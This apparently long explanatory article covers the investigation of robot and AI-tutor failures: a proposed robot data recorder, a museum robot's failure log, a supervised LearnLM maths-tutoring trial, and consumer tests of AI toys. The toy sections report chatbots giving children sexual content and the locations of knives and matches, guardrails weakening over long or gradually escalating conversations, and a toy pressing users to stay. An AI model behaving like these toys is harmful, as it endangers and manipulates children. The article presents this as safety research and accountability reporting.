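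The recorder stored 12 values every second. All of them dropped to zero when Paul fell, which supported his account, and the organisers had indeed cut the power. The investigators could not tell whether Paul had pushed Mike in the scuffle or Mike had tripped. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms, which counted against a push, but a real fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle sensors. The investigators recommended keeping co-workers at a safe distance, making a manager's order to stop work binding, and redesigning the exoskeleton so that a power failure can't freeze it under load.

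The investigators later wished they had read the log before the interviews, because they would have asked better questions. They also struggled to interpret the data without an exoskeleton expert on the team. The zeros were ambiguous, since a broken recorder could have produced them too. Winfield and colleagues therefore propose adding a "heartbeat", a regular log entry showing that the robot is on and working.

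These exercises are encouraging but not very demanding tests. The organisers chose causes that an investigation could uncover in a day. Carl Macrae, an authority on accident investigation, led all three investigations (Winfield, 2024, *New paper*). He had also co-written the project's investigation framework, although the original plan was to keep project researchers off the investigating team (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020, *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). A head teacher working from a log file without expert help might do much worse.

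### 11,325 failures in a museum

Lindsey, a robot that guides visitors around a museum in Lincoln, England, has produced a record of real failures. Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide (2023), in *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment*, report that it had worked for more than 446 days and travelled over 1,300 kilometres. Between January 2019 and October 2022 they counted 11,325 failures of seven types:

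| What happened | Times | Visitors helped | Robot recovered after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had pressed an emergency button | 340 | 166 (49%) | 166 |
| The bumper detected a collision | 3,525 | 3,220 (91%) | 3,220 |
| The robot was stuck near obstacles | 1,631 | 1,085 (67%) | 706 |
| The robot lost track of its position | 121 | 39 (32%) | 7 |
| The robot was in an area staff had closed to it | 44 | 15 (34%) | 0 |
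| Visitors walked away during a task | 470 | No recovery procedure | – |
| Visitors chose to stop a task early | 5,194 | No recovery procedure | – |

For the first five types, the robot asked people nearby for help. After a collision, its motors locked, and it asked for a gentle push, which released them. When it was stuck, it asked visitors to drag it clear. When it had lost its position, it asked them to fetch a staff member to return it to its charging station.

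Del Duchetto and colleagues suggest that people help more readily when the request is simple. In their comparison, visitors helped more than 85% of the time across the first two types and 63% of the time across the next three. The emergency button doesn't fit this pattern. Releasing it is very simple, yet visitors did so less than half the time, and they were more willing to drag a stuck robot out of a corner. Perhaps some had pressed the button on purpose, or hesitated to touch a safety control.

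In 46% of the recorded entries, visitors chose to stop early. A family that left for lunch counts the same as one that found the robot tedious, so these entries don't show that the robot did anything wrong. The record also includes only failures that the developers had programmed the robot to detect. If Lindsey gave a school group the wrong date for an exhibit, the error would not appear in the table.

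The team has used some of these failures for training. In earlier work, people showed Lindsey how to get out of places where its navigation usually failed. A separate learning algorithm adjusted the robot's behaviour to make visitors less likely to stop or leave. Developers need to monitor the effects of that goal in an educational robot, because the robot could become better at holding people's attention without teaching them more.

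A museum could use such totals to decide what to fix first, which it couldn't do from a staged accident. But the totals don't show what the robot sensed before any one of its 3,525 collisions. An investigator would need something like the black box to find that out.

### The humanoid that grabbed a student

On 23 April 2026, a humanoid robot was dancing at the opening of a university sports event in Shanxi, China, when it suddenly turned and put its arms around a nearby student. Staff separated them immediately, ZDNet Korea reports. The university called it a malfunction and said that nobody had programmed the movement. The robot's supplier blamed radio interference from several drones operating at the same time. As a video spread, some viewers wondered whether the robot was conscious.

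ZDNet Korea mentions no log data for or against the supplier's explanation. With a black box, investigators could start with the Wi-Fi field. If the signal weakened just before the robot turned, the timing would be consistent with interference. If the signal stayed strong, interference would look less likely, although data can be corrupted even when the signal strength reading is high. The draft standard has no field for other kinds of radio link, so if the operator used one, the manufacturer would have had to define its own field.

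The commands, decision codes and motor positions could help explain why the robot hugged someone instead of stopping, which a weak signal would not. If the software acted on a garbled or delayed command, the log should contain that command shortly before the turn. If the software was sending ordinary dance moves while the gyroscope showed the robot facing the wrong way, the "hug" may have been choreography performed in the wrong place. If the arms did not follow the commanded positions, the fault probably lay in the motors or their control. A clear, intact command to hug would suggest someone had sent it.

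The draft's suggested interval of two seconds would be too slow for this, because a humanoid could turn and close its arms between two records. Investigators could also repeat the dance with the drones on and then with them off, keeping everyone out of reach.

Gao Huan, a professor at Chongqing Normal University, thought the cause was probably a combination of control errors and poor on-site safeguards. Gao considered it more important to ask whether anything was in place to prevent contact if the robot malfunctioned. Gao recommended rehearsals, an emergency stop, dedicated staff and a clear safety distance, which would have protected the student whatever the cause.

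### What a log of decisions leaves out

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a black box would let investigators discover "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot that follows written rules, since the log can show which rule applied. SPARC would also be fairly easy to trace, because its software could log the stored example that best matched the situation. A neural network, however, computes its output from a very large number of learned values, and usually no single value explains the result. A decision code would show what the network chose, but any reason stored with it would have to come from another source.

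Investigators can learn more by running the decision again and changing one input at a time to see when the choice changes, much as in why-because analysis. To do this, they need the exact original inputs, the same version of the network and any random numbers it used. The draft standard does not require a manufacturer to keep any of these.

Asking the robot to explain itself is also possible but risky. Winfield and colleagues hope the recorder will help robots answer the question "Why did you just do that?", though they admit that a robot able to read its own recorder would break the one-way rule. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues (2024) consider how robots' new ability to produce detailed accounts of their own behaviour affects investigations. When a language model explains an earlier reply, it generates new text, which may sound convincing without describing what produced the reply. Webb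 and colleagues had already warned against taking a robot's account at face value.

Manufacturers are also free to ignore the standard. A recorder costs money and may produce evidence against the company that installed it. Aviation reduces this legal risk by keeping safety investigations separate from blame and legal claims. Social robots had no comparable system in 2021, when Winfield and colleagues could find no British agency dedicated to investigating accidents with these robots. Accidents and near misses in schools would go to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, but the researchers doubted it had the expertise. A family with a faulty robot toy could only contact the manufacturer.

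The recorder intrudes most on privacy where it would be most useful. It had to keep a child's voice to catch the mistake in Pip's log, and in a bedroom it would also record siblings and friends. Old recordings are eventually overwritten, but the draft sets no limit on how long that can take. A manufacturer could keep sound for a few minutes and save it for longer only after a collision or a parent's report, but this would lose evidence of anything nobody noticed at the time.

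### Recording a robot that runs on a language model

The draft appeared in May 2022, before language models were common in toys. It has fields for the child's transcribed words, the robot's reply and the sound, but not for the full prompt, the model's version and settings, the unfiltered reply or the filter's result. A manufacturer could record these in its own *sysX* fields, but if every company did this differently, investigators would lose the main benefit of a standard.

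The model's version would have to appear in every robot data record. The draft allows only one meta data record, so if the version were stored there, an update would make older replies seem to come from the new model. The toy should also store the provider's identifier for each request, so that investigators can find the matching entry in the provider's log. Space is not much of an obstacle, since a 3,000-word prompt takes up about 18 kilobytes as plain text, far less than one of the draft's camera stills.

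The draft's command field can record a supervisor's instruction, such as "Halt", but the draft has no field to record that a supervisor let an action go ahead by not responding, as the teacher could with SPARC.

The Responsible Technology Institute reports that RoboTIPS presented the standard to experts and policymakers at a parliamentary roundtable. Winfield promised further versions, and the project had also hoped for separate standards for different kinds of robot, including one for toys and educational robots. RoboTIPS' list of *publications and useful links*, which runs to 2025, contains neither a revised draft nor a toy standard. None of the project's accounts mentions a company that sells a robot with the recorder built in. The closest is Tribonix, which lent its exoskeleton for the warehouse accident.

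## A chat tutor whose every message was checked by a person

In a 2025 trial in British schools, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a maths learning platform, had a language model draft replies to students aged 13 to 15. A human tutor checked each draft before the student saw it, and approved, edited or rewrote it. These decisions served as a log of the model's behaviour. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports how the tutors handled all 3,617 drafts. The figures help show how well human corrections measure a model's unexpected behaviour.

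### From a wrong answer to an approved reply

Hundreds of British secondary schools use Eedi in maths lessons. Its multiple-choice questions each have one right answer and three wrong ones. Every wrong answer matches a common misconception, so a wrong choice gives a clue to the student's mistake.

The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students at five schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to the platform's usual help, a short pre-written hint after a wrong answer. The other 74 got a text chat. At the start of each chat, the platform randomly assigned a human tutor to work alone or to supervise LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained further for teaching. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs.

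For each reply, the platform sent LearnLM the question, the student's wrong answer, the likely misconception, the conversation so far and a system prompt. The prompt contained instructions to ask short Socratic questions, which lead students to find their own mistake, and not to give the answer away. The draft then went to the tutor, who had to revise it until they were satisfied before sending it as their own message. Nothing reached the student until the tutor sent it, whereas the NAO robot in Plymouth carried out any proposal its teacher left unanswered.

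The platform logged the model's draft, the tutor's action and the final message. From this, a developer can see what the model would have sent and what an experienced teacher preferred, which is more information than most complaints contain.

### What the tutors changed

The tutors sent 2,691 drafts (74.4%) unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. The paper's headline figure of 76.4% also includes drafts in which the tutor changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji.

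The researchers measured each change by its edit distance, the smallest number of single characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. One draft mentioned "three numbers" when there were two. Changing "three" to "two" takes two replacements and two deletions, so the edit distance is 4. The median edit had a distance of 59, or a few words.

Small distances can hide important corrections. A later review of the edits found five drafts with factual or language errors:

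| Problem in the draft | Tutor's correction | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the student was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2 | Changed 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Put the Chinese word for "triangle" in an English sentence | Deleted it | 3 |
| Referred to three numbers | Changed "three" to "two" | 4 |
| Told the student they had answered "Certain" | Changed it to "Impossible" | 9 |
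| Gave the value of the student's answer as 0.3 and repeated a phrase | Changed it to 0.5 and rewrote the question | 59 |

The first correction has the same edit distance as deleting an emoji, so the 76.4% of drafts that supposedly needed little or no editing include one of the five errors.

The review also sorted the edits by apparent purpose. Pacing accounted for 44.3%, factual or contextual clarity for 33.6%, and tone or persona for 19.5%. The main text discusses pacing and tone as the two main reasons and leaves clarity to an appendix, although clarity accounts for more edits (about 310) than tone (about 180). Few of the clarity edits corrected errors. In the published example, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in context, and the tutor changed the question to how many students were in the class.

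In most pacing edits, the tutor let a student move on after finding the right answer, where LearnLM's draft kept asking why it was right. One tutor said a typical student would respond, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" All five tutors interviewed raised this problem.

A later experiment with a different chat tutor, Khanmigo Lite, found a similar problem. Researchers at the University of Cambridge gave 149 sixth-formers very hard maths problems, with help from a human tutor, the chat tutor or a search engine. Afterwards, 19.2% of those with the chat tutor felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of those with a human tutor, according to News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026). The chat tutor's students also reported pushing themselves harder. Megan Ennion, who led the study, thinks this is probably because a chatbot is worse than a teacher at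 reading confusion and frustration. The study covered a single session at one college, so it shows only that the problem isn't limited to LearnLM.

But the system prompt had requested some of the behaviour that the tutors removed. It said that a student who knew the answer could go back to the lesson, but it also allowed the model to "dig deeper" in case the student was guessing. It asked for "a creative variety of emojis", and the tutors deleted many of them. Because the model was following its instructions in these cases, a developer could fix much of this by rewriting a few lines of the prompt.

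An edit rate can therefore overstate how often a model does something its developer didn't intend. It also depends on who is editing, because a tutor who likes to explain things quickly will cut more questions than one who doesn't. The paper gives no separate edit rates for the 17 tutors. The edit rate also misses unplanned replies that a tutor likes, because those go out unchanged.

### Nobody reread the approved drafts

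The LearnLM team and Eedi write that they audited all 3,617 drafts, but their methods section describes a narrower check. They counted the drafts that tutors had approved unchanged. For the 926 edited drafts, another Google model suggested a reason for each edit, and two researchers refined the categories. Two expert tutors checked each edited draft alongside its final message and flagged anything harmful or false. They found the five errors in the table and nothing harmful.

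Neither the methods section nor the appendix on edits describes a second reading of the 2,691 approved drafts. The reported error rate of 0.1% is the number of errors found among the other 926 drafts divided by all 3,617. That rate is correct only if the tutors caught every error during the live sessions. About one more error reached a student if they caught four in five, and five more did if they caught half.

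The tutors were experienced teachers who had good reason to be careful because they took responsibility for each message, and they could see the question and the conversation. A cruel or dangerous message would have stood out, but a wrong digit in a friendly, fluent sentence is much easier to miss, particularly for someone handling several chats at once.

In a simulation after the trial, six tutors took on new chats every minute, with colleagues playing the students, until they could no longer keep up. They managed an average of 3.5 chats at a time with LearnLM and 2.3 without it. From this, the researchers estimate that a tutor using LearnLM could handle about 41 supervised sessions an hour. A typical session in the trial had about eight turns, so a tutor working at that rate would have to judge a draft roughly every 11 seconds while also following the students' replies. Tutors in the real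 trial may have had more time, but the published results don't include how long they spent on each draft.

The teacher of the NAO robot coped with too many proposals by refusing even good ones. A tutor who finds three in four drafts acceptable could do the opposite and approve drafts too readily. The team could have checked for this by having a second person read all the approved drafts, which would have taken about 15 hours at 20 seconds each. It could also have planted drafts with known errors in the simulation, where no real student was at risk, and counted how many the tutors caught.

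Nobody audited the human tutors' messages in the same way, so it is unclear whether 0.1% is better or worse than a teacher's usual error rate. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, an outside assessment of the trial, suggests that teachers might make about one error in every thousand things they tell a class, but notes that reliable data are lacking.

### How much a count of zero can rule out

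Suppose every approved draft really was harmless. A model that produces harmful messages very rarely could still get through 3,617 drafts without producing one. If each draft independently has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of seeing none in *n* drafts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a count of zero. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the answer is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. For 3,617 drafts it gives 0.083%, or about one harmful message in 1,200.

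That is an upper limit, and the real rate could be far lower. But at that rate, a service that sent a million messages would send about 830 harmful ones, so the trial can't show that the service would be safe without review.

The limit also relies on two assumptions that the trial doesn't fully meet. The first is that the drafts are independent. Drafts in the same chat share a student, a question and a history, so if a conversation turns bad, several replies may go wrong together. Counting conversations instead of drafts is more cautious. The analysis of students' learning included 467 supervised sessions, which gives a limit of 3/467, or about 0.64% (one session in 156).

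The second assumption is that tutors noticed every harmful draft. If they noticed only half, the limit for single messages would double to about 0.17%.

Even a perfect count would apply only to similar use. These students were answering set maths questions during school hours, which gives a model few occasions to say something dangerous. The testers who got Miko 3 to suggest a roof to jump from were deliberately trying to draw out harmful answers.

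Five errors are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Even if the tutors caught every error, the data would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.32%.

### What the tutors and students gained

All five tutors interviewed praised LearnLM's questions, and three said supervising it had improved their own teaching. One recalled thinking, "Oh, I hadn't thought of explaining it that way before". Another said she used to concentrate on working out the misconception herself, but the drafts prompted her to ask students what had led them to their answer.

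These unexpected behaviours had a good effect, but they didn't show up in the edit figures, and the researchers learned about them by asking. A button for marking a draft as unusually good would have recorded them in the log, where a developer could find them and try to preserve them in the next version.

The evidence is still thin because it comes only from what a few tutors said about themselves. The paper doesn't report a comparison of the messages that tutors wrote alone in the first and last weeks, which could have shown whether they had begun to ask more questions of this kind. Other projects offer some support. In a Stanford trial of Tutor CoPilot, which offers human tutors three suggested replies, tutors with the tool were 10 percentage points more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, according to FutureEd's *Research Notes*. But they could see the suggestions at the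 time, so this doesn't show that the habit would last. Teachers in Sierra Leone who prepared lessons with Google's Gemini also reported finding new ways to explain fractions (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*).

The students' results were also a surprise. Eedi had hoped that LearnLM would do almost as well as the human tutors, according to the company's *AI in Education #7*. On a second try at the same question, 93.0% of students succeeded after a supervised session, 91.2% after a session with a human alone and 65.4% after a hint. The gap between supervised sessions and human tutors was larger on the first question of the next topic, which 66.2% answered correctly after a supervised session, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint.

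The advantage over human tutors was therefore 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%. Eedi was less cautious in its press release, whose headline said that AI tutoring with human review "outperforms" human-only support.

The true uncertainty may be even greater. The comparison uses 704 sessions from at most 74 students, and although the analysis adjusts for each student's earlier performance, it apparently treats repeated sessions with the same student as separate evidence. It also includes only sessions after which the student started the next topic on the same day, which were 70% of the supervised sessions and 75% of the others. Supervised chats tended to last longer, so if slower students ran out of time more often in them, the remaining supervised group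 would look stronger than it should.

If the gain is real, it has several possible explanations. Bibi Groot, who helped lead the research at Eedi, suspects that the human tutors found and fixed misconceptions quickly, while LearnLM made students think about their own reasoning. In Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), she instead credits detailed information about what each student had studied over the previous 20 weeks. The published system prompt doesn't support that very well, because its worked example gives the student's year group, predicted score, current question and misconception, but no 20-week history.

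If Groot's first explanation is right, the persistent questions that annoyed students may also have helped them on the next topic, and tutors may have cut some of them too soon. These pacing edits may equally have kept students from giving up. The trial can't separate these effects because the tutors chose when to step in.

### Why the results don't transfer to an unsupervised tutor

The researchers never tested LearnLM without a human tutor, though FutureEd concludes from the trial that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". A typical session had eight drafts, and a quarter of all drafts were edited, so a human tutor would make about two changes per session. If the edits fell at random, only about one session in eleven would have had none. The edits probably clustered in difficult conversations, so the real share was likely higher, but the students' results still came from LearnLM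 and a human tutor working together. A reader of Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* similarly objected that these students in effect had two tutors.

LearnLM's drafts might have been worse without supervision. Each time it wrote one, it received the conversation so far, presumably including the tutor's corrections. When a tutor changed "Certain" to "Impossible", the next draft could build on the right answer, whereas an unsupervised model might have built on its own mistake. The error rate in the trial therefore applies to a model whose earlier errors a person kept correcting.

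The trial also couldn't measure the harm errors do, because the human tutors removed the ones they noticed. No More Marking estimates that a student who exchanged 50 messages with a chat tutor like this one in every maths lesson, five lessons a week for 35 weeks, would see about 12 errors a year. In an ordinary classroom, somebody usually notices when the teacher makes a mistake, but a student alone with a chat tutor has no classmates to confirm that something looks wrong.

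Part of the prompt would have become false as well. It told LearnLM not to let students know it was a bot, and one of its sample replies reminded rude students that they were speaking to a real person. That was partly true while a teacher approved each message. (The students had agreed to take part knowing that their tutors might use AI, though nothing on the screen told them when.)

Trials of AI tutors that students use directly have had mixed results. Ghahramani reports that in an eight-week trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, those who used Gemini in teacher-led lessons gained 0.258 standard deviations in maths over the comparison group. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one study that suggested possible benefits for struggling middle schoolers and another in which an AI assistant lowered college students' grades. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human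 counterparts* (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, December 2026) reported that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford SCALE, 2026) counts 52 studies able to test cause and effect, up from 20 in March, but still describes the evidence as sparse.

### The second trial and the move away from checking everything

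Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week trial with 1,525 students in 10 British secondary schools. One group gets static materials, one gets a human tutor, and two get an AI tutor whose every message is reviewed by a person. One version of the AI receives only the current question and misconception. The other also receives the student's past results and earlier misconceptions, so the trial can test whether Groot was right about the value of that information.

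The design fixes some weaknesses of the first trial. Each student stays in one group throughout, so the effects can build up, and the main outcome is an independent maths test. With the planned 1,200 students, the trial would have a 99% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two AI versions, but only a 59% chance of detecting one of 0.1, according to its registration, Brazão's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026). A null result therefore wouldn't rule out a small benefit. No group uses the AI without supervision, so this trial, like the first, won't show what happens when nobody checks the messages.

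Eedi first promised results for summer 2026 and later for September, but had published none by early December.

The company plans to stop checking every message. Groot wants the AI to run by itself and alert a human moderator when a conversation goes off track, according to Eedi. There is a clear financial case for the change. In the simulation, checking every draft cut the estimated cost of a session by only 13.6%, from about £1.00 to 86p, because the tutor's time was still by far the largest expense. But while a rude or stalled conversation may be easy to detect, an error like the wrong highest common factor, which appeared in a polite and otherwise fine message, may not trigger an alert.

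A trial led from Harvard is testing Eedi with less supervision. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026), the trial's registration, describes a study in the 2026–27 school year with 28 schools and a planned 15,000 students. The AI starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when a student asks for help. The registration does not mention anyone approving individual messages. Its listed outcomes are maths scores and surveys of students and teachers, and do not include a count of the AI's errors.

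## An AI teddy bear withdrawn from sale and tested again

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear from the company FoloToy. A child holds down a button in the bear's paw and speaks, and a speaker zipped inside plays a language model's reply. Nobody checks the replies before the child hears them, unlike in Eedi's first trial, where a teacher read every message before a student saw it.

In November 2025, the consumer group PIRG published its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Adults had talked for up to an hour with Kumma, FoloToy's AI teddy bear, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear discussed sexual topics in detail and told them where to find knives and matches. A day after the report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's rules, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy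 stopped selling its AI toys and began an internal safety audit. By December the bear was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light a match or discussed the sexual topics described in the report.

### How PIRG tested the toys

PIRG bought four toys that cost less than $200 each: Kumma; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to the AI model of the same name; Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a screen for a face; and Robot MINI, a plastic robot. Robot MINI couldn't stay online long enough to be tested, so the results cover the other three.

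The testers worked from a list of questions about where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and about sex, drugs and violence. They also told each toy that they had to leave, to see whether it would try to make them stay. They asked each toy about unsuitable topics at the start of a conversation and again later in a longer one, which lasted between 10 minutes and an hour.

The testers set the child's age to five on Grok and Miko 3. Kumma had no age setting. Its website let parents type in a few lines about their child, but the testers saw no sign that the bear used them. Unless FoloToy stated in its own instructions to the model that the user was a child, the model may have had no indication of this.

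No children took part in the tests. PIRG consulted specialists in developmental psychology, who supported its concerns and testing method. Kumma's replies varied between attempts, and Murray and colleagues printed what they call a sample. They quote conversations without giving rates, so readers learn what Kumma could say but not how often it would say it. The LearnLM trial counted every draft but included hardly any conversations likely to provoke a dangerous reply.

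### What Kumma said, and on which model

At the start of a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid mature topics. Miko 3 referred the user to a grown-up, and Grok said it wasn't sure and changed the subject. Kumma usually gave a little information before suggesting something more fun.

Kumma was less careful about household dangers. When a tester asked where to find knives, it named two likely places in a kitchen and added that an adult should help. A filter that looked only for advice to ask an adult would have passed this reply, even though it also told a child where to look. Miko 3 gave locations for matches and plastic bags, and Grok only for plastic bags.

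Kumma went much further in the long conversations. One began with a children's cartoon and innocent ideas for a date. When the tester used a single sexual term, Kumma explained it, listed variations and asked which sounded the most fun. In other conversations, the bear brought up explicit scenarios that nobody had mentioned. Murray and colleagues were surprised by how quickly the conversations escalated and how much of the new material came from the bear.

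All of this happened on GPT-4o, the default setting. But owners could choose a different model on FoloToy's website, and Kumma was running Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, when it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Later accounts often merge these findings. The Defender's *'Not for Kids'*, for example, mentions the match instructions as part of the research that led OpenAI to ban FoloToy, although they came from a competitor's model that OpenAI didn't control.

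FoloToy also needed to test each model it offered separately, because the same bear with the same instructions may behave well on one model and badly on another. An investigator who didn't know which model was running might complain to the wrong company.

### Why guardrails weaken in long conversations

OpenAI had described this weakness three months before PIRG's report. In an August 2025 statement, which Murray and colleagues quote, the company said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation got longer.

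Part of the explanation is probably that the model reads the system prompt together with the conversation so far, so the prompt becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. Suppose a toy has a 300-word system prompt, and each question and answer together take 60 words. At three exchanges a minute, the instructions make up 63% of the text after one minute, 8% after 20 minutes and 4% after 40. A model doesn't give every word equal weight, so the instructions may have more influence than these percentages suggest.

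That other text includes the toy's own replies. Because a model matches its replies to the earlier text, one slightly unsuitable reply makes another more likely. A user can exploit this by changing the subject gradually, so that each question goes only slightly beyond the last answer. A filter that checks each reply separately may find nothing seriously wrong with any single reply.

Models can also accept only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the software has to drop or summarise the oldest part. If the child's age appeared only there, the model would stop receiving it. This might explain why two toys in PIRG's 2026 tests began as if they knew they were speaking to a child and later lost that context, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. The testers heard only the replies, though, and would have needed the full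 prompts to tell which of these mechanisms was responsible.

Miko 3 avoided the problem in 2025 because it retained almost nothing a user had said. Each question effectively started a new conversation, so its guardrails could not weaken over a long exchange. When a tester told it that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what his favourite colour was, it couldn't tell him. Such a short memory would be a serious handicap for a tutor, which needs to remember the mistake a child made a minute ago.

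Grok remembered more and still kept to its limits. It readily talked about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but when a tester asked whether they would carry weapons, it steered the game back to make-believe. So long conversations don't always end badly. A developer can repeat the safety instructions next to the child's latest message, have the filter read several exchanges together, or start a new conversation after a set time. The developer still has to test conversations as long as the ones children will have. Murray and colleagues advise parents to try a toy for at least an hour before handing it over, because 15 minutes isn't enough.

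### The audit and the bear's return

FoloToy disclosed little about its audit. The National (2025) reports that, according to PIRG, the company changed the bear afterwards. This account omits most of what other developers could learn from, including which conversations FoloToy reviewed, which guardrail had failed, what the company changed, and how many times it repeated the original questions before putting the bear back on sale.

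Accounts also conflict over which model powered the bear when it returned. OpenAI said it had banned FoloToy, which would mean the bear came back on another company's model. FoloToy could easily have switched, since its website already offered one. If the bear came back on an OpenAI model, OpenAI had either lifted the ban or failed to enforce it. The terms of the suspension were never made public, so they can't be used to determine which model the bear ran on.

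This uncertainty affects how much credit the audit deserves. PIRG's December test found a real improvement, but a change of model could have caused it even if FoloToy had not improved its instructions or filters. In that case, another change of model could undo the improvement.

FoloToy's chief executive objected to the findings, saying that the testers had used words children would not use. His objection was reasonable for the sexual conversations. Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and in the most explicit conversation the tester raised several sexual topics and kept asking about them. Tests like this can't show how many children heard anything similar.

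The reply doesn't work for the knives, because a five-year-old could easily ask where they are. It is also weak for much of the sexual material, because the bear was the one that introduced it. A child who repeated one word heard on television or from an older sibling would not need to know the other terms for the bear to bring them up.

A toy may also respond to words the child never said. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a tester asked it to dance, it described a way of celebrating in the game. This happened to several testers, including when the age was set to five. The conversation stayed mild, but the mistake shows why a toy maker can't rely on children's vocabulary to keep a toy off unsuitable topics.

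If FoloToy kept records of real conversations, it might have been able to support the chief executive's argument by counting how many reached sexual topics, and how often the child or the bear raised them first. PIRG found no published information about what the company kept. Without such a count, the claim that children don't talk this way is a reasonable guess about what children would ask, and it has little bearing on how the bear should answer.

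### Seven toys a year later

For its November 2026 report, PIRG tested seven toys, including the three it had managed to test the year before. All seven told testers something about where to find dangerous household objects, and two gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, according to *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao* on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, which cites PIRG's Maryland branch. Two discussed sexual topics.

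ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*, Daily Voice and KERO give more detail about each toy:

| Toy | Other findings in PIRG's 2026 tests |
|---|---|
| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Miko 3 | No longer tried to keep a user who wanted to leave; parents could turn the chatbot off |
| Ebloma ILY Yeti | Mostly kept away from mature topics |
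| Curio Grok | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Ropet Kamomo | Listened in the same way, and took photos unexpectedly |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Guardrails began to weaken after about 20 minutes; gave sexually explicit answers |
| GoLabs AI Panda | Guardrails weakened after 30 to 40 minutes; gave sexually explicit answers and match-lighting steps |

Kumma's improvement seems real, because it held up in long conversations a year after the first report. But the bear was still one of the seven toys that revealed where to find something dangerous, so FoloToy had fixed the worst problem but not all of them. PIRG had also published some of its 2025 questions and the bear's answers. A company can block the exact conversations that were published, so a retest is most convincing when testers raise the same topics in a different way.

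In 2025, the Miko robot shook its head and looked frightened when a tester asked to go, and once responded to "I want to play with my friends" by starting a nursery rhyme video. PIRG couldn't tell whether anyone at the company had intended this behaviour. Miko's maker later gave parents a switch that turns off the chatbot but leaves the games and stories working. This is useful when nobody fully understands the fault, because families can keep using the parts of the toy that behave predictably.

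The Ropet toy took pictures of a tester even in Minor Mode, which Ropet claims prevents new photos. A transcript wouldn't show this, so to investigate it a developer would need a log of when the camera operated and what triggered it.

The panda could remember earlier conversations and resume one a month later. Once its guardrails had weakened, turning it off and on did not restore them. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told KERO that the toy might therefore carry something from a conversation with an adult or older sibling into a later one with a younger child.

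The likely reason is that the panda's memory is stored separately from the current conversation, perhaps on a server, and the software adds it to each new prompt. A restart would then clear the conversation but not the memory. GoLabs could give each member of the family a separate memory, and stop saving anything from a conversation once a filter has blocked a reply. It would also need to include the memory in its logs, because an engineer who used a new panda to investigate a parent's complaint would be testing one with an empty memory, and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

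The bunny's sellers had no such excuse for being surprised, because PIRG had drawn sexually explicit answers from it in December 2025. A spokesperson for Alilo told NBC News that the company was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". Eleven months later, PIRG judged that any fix made since was insufficient. The guardrails now took about 20 minutes to weaken, so a company that retested the bunny with short conversations could easily have believed that it had solved the problem.

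NBC News ran its own tests and found in 2025 that Miiloo, a toy from the Chinese company Miriat, gave detailed instructions for lighting matches and sharpening knives. Miiloo also repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan as established fact. Miriat did not answer a request for comment, according to NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*.

The following year, tests by NBC News and PIRG found a wider range of problems, which Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* summarises. Testers coaxed the GoLabs panda into helping them look for a gun and the key to its lockbox. Another toy gave an accurate but graphic account of Mussolini's execution. A rabbit called B.B. Hue, which its maker markets as educational, regularly misspelled words such as "apple". PIRG's questions about knives and sex would not reveal the misspellings, which are a basic fault in a toy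 that claims to teach spelling.

### Who had the power to act

Four kinds of organisation could have done something about Kumma or the panda, and each could see a different part of the problem:

| Organisation | What it can see | What it can do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy maker | Potentially every prompt, reply and setting | Change the instructions, filters, memory or model; stop sales | FoloToy paused sales and changed the bear |
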